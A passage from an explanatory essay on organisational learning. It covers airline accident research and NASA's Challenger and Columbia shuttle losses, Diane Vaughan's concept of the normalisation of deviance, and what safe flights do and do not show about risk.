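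Changes in reporting also affect the records. Haunschild and Sullivan began their study period in 1983 because accident reporting changed that year. In 1984 the FAA introduced a computerised system that substantially increased the number of incidents reported. They therefore analysed accidents separately, because accidents are difficult to conceal, and found that varied causes were still associated with fewer accidents.

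Finally, Haunschild and Sullivan had to leave a third of the yearly records out of their main analysis, because the variety of past causes is undefined for an airline with no recent accidents. They applied a statistical correction, but the airlines that had learned best may have been among those with no recent accidents.

### Challenger and Columbia

A close study of one organisation can show what these totals don't, including how people come to ignore warnings after seeing many of them. NASA lost two space shuttles, seventeen years apart, and investigators wrote at length about both losses.

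The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its boosters had failed in unusually cold weather. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the rings under the original design, but engineers had found damage to them on earlier flights.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She found that each time engineers saw damage, they analysed it and gave technical reasons why the shuttle could still fly. Each safe return seemed to confirm the analysis, and somewhat worse damage then looked like a small step from what they had already accepted. Vaughan disagreed with the many people who believed that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

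She called this the normalisation of deviance, a gradual process in which people get so used to a departure from the standard that they stop seeing it as one. A NASA history newsletter (2023) counts the idea among her most influential contributions. The idea explains how careful people can reach a dangerous position without anyone making an obviously reckless decision.

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint that had failed and set up a safety office at its headquarters. It then flew 87 missions without losing a shuttle.

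On 16 January 2003, less than a minute and a half into Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam fell off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. *Reaching for the stars is the ultimate challenge* (Times Higher Education, 2005) gives its weight as 1.7 pounds. Sixteen days later, as Columbia returned, superheated air entered the hole the foam had made and melted the wing's aluminium structure (Logsdon, *Space is Hard*, 2015). All seven astronauts died.

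The shuttle's original requirements did not allow debris to hit it. Yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which it had pictures. Managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights. In October 2002, a piece of foam from Atlantis's tank hit one of the boosters. The University of Colorado Denver reports that there was little follow-up because the mission was a success. The same kind of event on Columbia led to a major investigation and 29 recommendations.

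The shuttle's safe returns were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Before Columbia's last flight, shuttles had completed 111 missions without foam destroying one. If the risk had been a constant 1% per flight, the chance of a record that good would have been about one in three. Even a risk of nearly 3% per flight would have been hard to rule out.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. For example, the safety office still depended on the shuttle programme for money and staff, which made it hard for the office to challenge the programme's managers. The programme's budget had lost around 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, and managers were under pressure to meet a deadline for the International Space Station.

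### How far the parallel holds

If the Board was right that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident, the agency had less to forget than people usually assume. The decay model would fit the usual account, that NASA learned from Challenger and then forgot, since only about 14% of a lesson would remain after 17 years even at the slow rate estimated for launch failures.

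NASA also kept some of what it had learned. The redesigned joint never caused another accident, because the lesson was built into the booster rather than left to memory. UPI (2004) observed that one lesson from Challenger did work on the day of the Columbia accident, when NASA appointed the investigation board within about two hours under procedures it had adopted after losing Challenger.

The two accidents also differ in what managers could have done. On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold, and managers could have waited for a warmer day. On Columbia, the foam had already damaged the shuttle by the time anyone noticed the strike. Managers could still have looked for the damage, but it is uncertain whether NASA could have saved the crew.

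Vaughan worked with the Board and helped to write its comparison of the two accidents, so its agreement with her is not independent confirmation. Hindsight is also a problem, because investigators naturally trace the history of the one deviation that killed people. The shuttle had thousands of parts and never flew exactly to specification, so engineers must have accepted many other deviations that never caused harm. Researchers would have to study those too to know how dangerous normalisation is.

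Relaxing a standard can be a form of learning when careful tests show that the original limit was too cautious. But NASA managers had accepted the risk of foam strikes mostly because earlier shuttles had survived them. Before the Columbia accident, nobody had tested what a large piece of foam would do to the front edge of the wing. When the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had one fired at a wing panel in July 2003, it made a hole about 16 inches across.

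Organisations could look for such risks by reviewing their successes. A Harvard Business School article on NASA's Mars missions argues that engineers may have made as many mistakes on Pathfinder, which succeeded in 1997, as on the Polar Lander, which failed in 1999. NASA will never know whether they did, because it did not review its successful missions in detail.

NASA responded differently to foam loss after Columbia. In 2002, a piece of foam from the tank hit a booster, but this did not delay the next launch. When Discovery flew in July 2005, a large piece came off the tank and missed the shuttle. Discovery landed safely, but NASA flew no more shuttles for almost a year while it worked on the tank.

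The shuttle flew 22 missions between the Columbia accident and its retirement in 2011, and all returned safely. If the risk had stayed at its earlier average of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe returns would still have been about two in three. The year's delay is therefore better evidence than the safe landings that NASA had learned.
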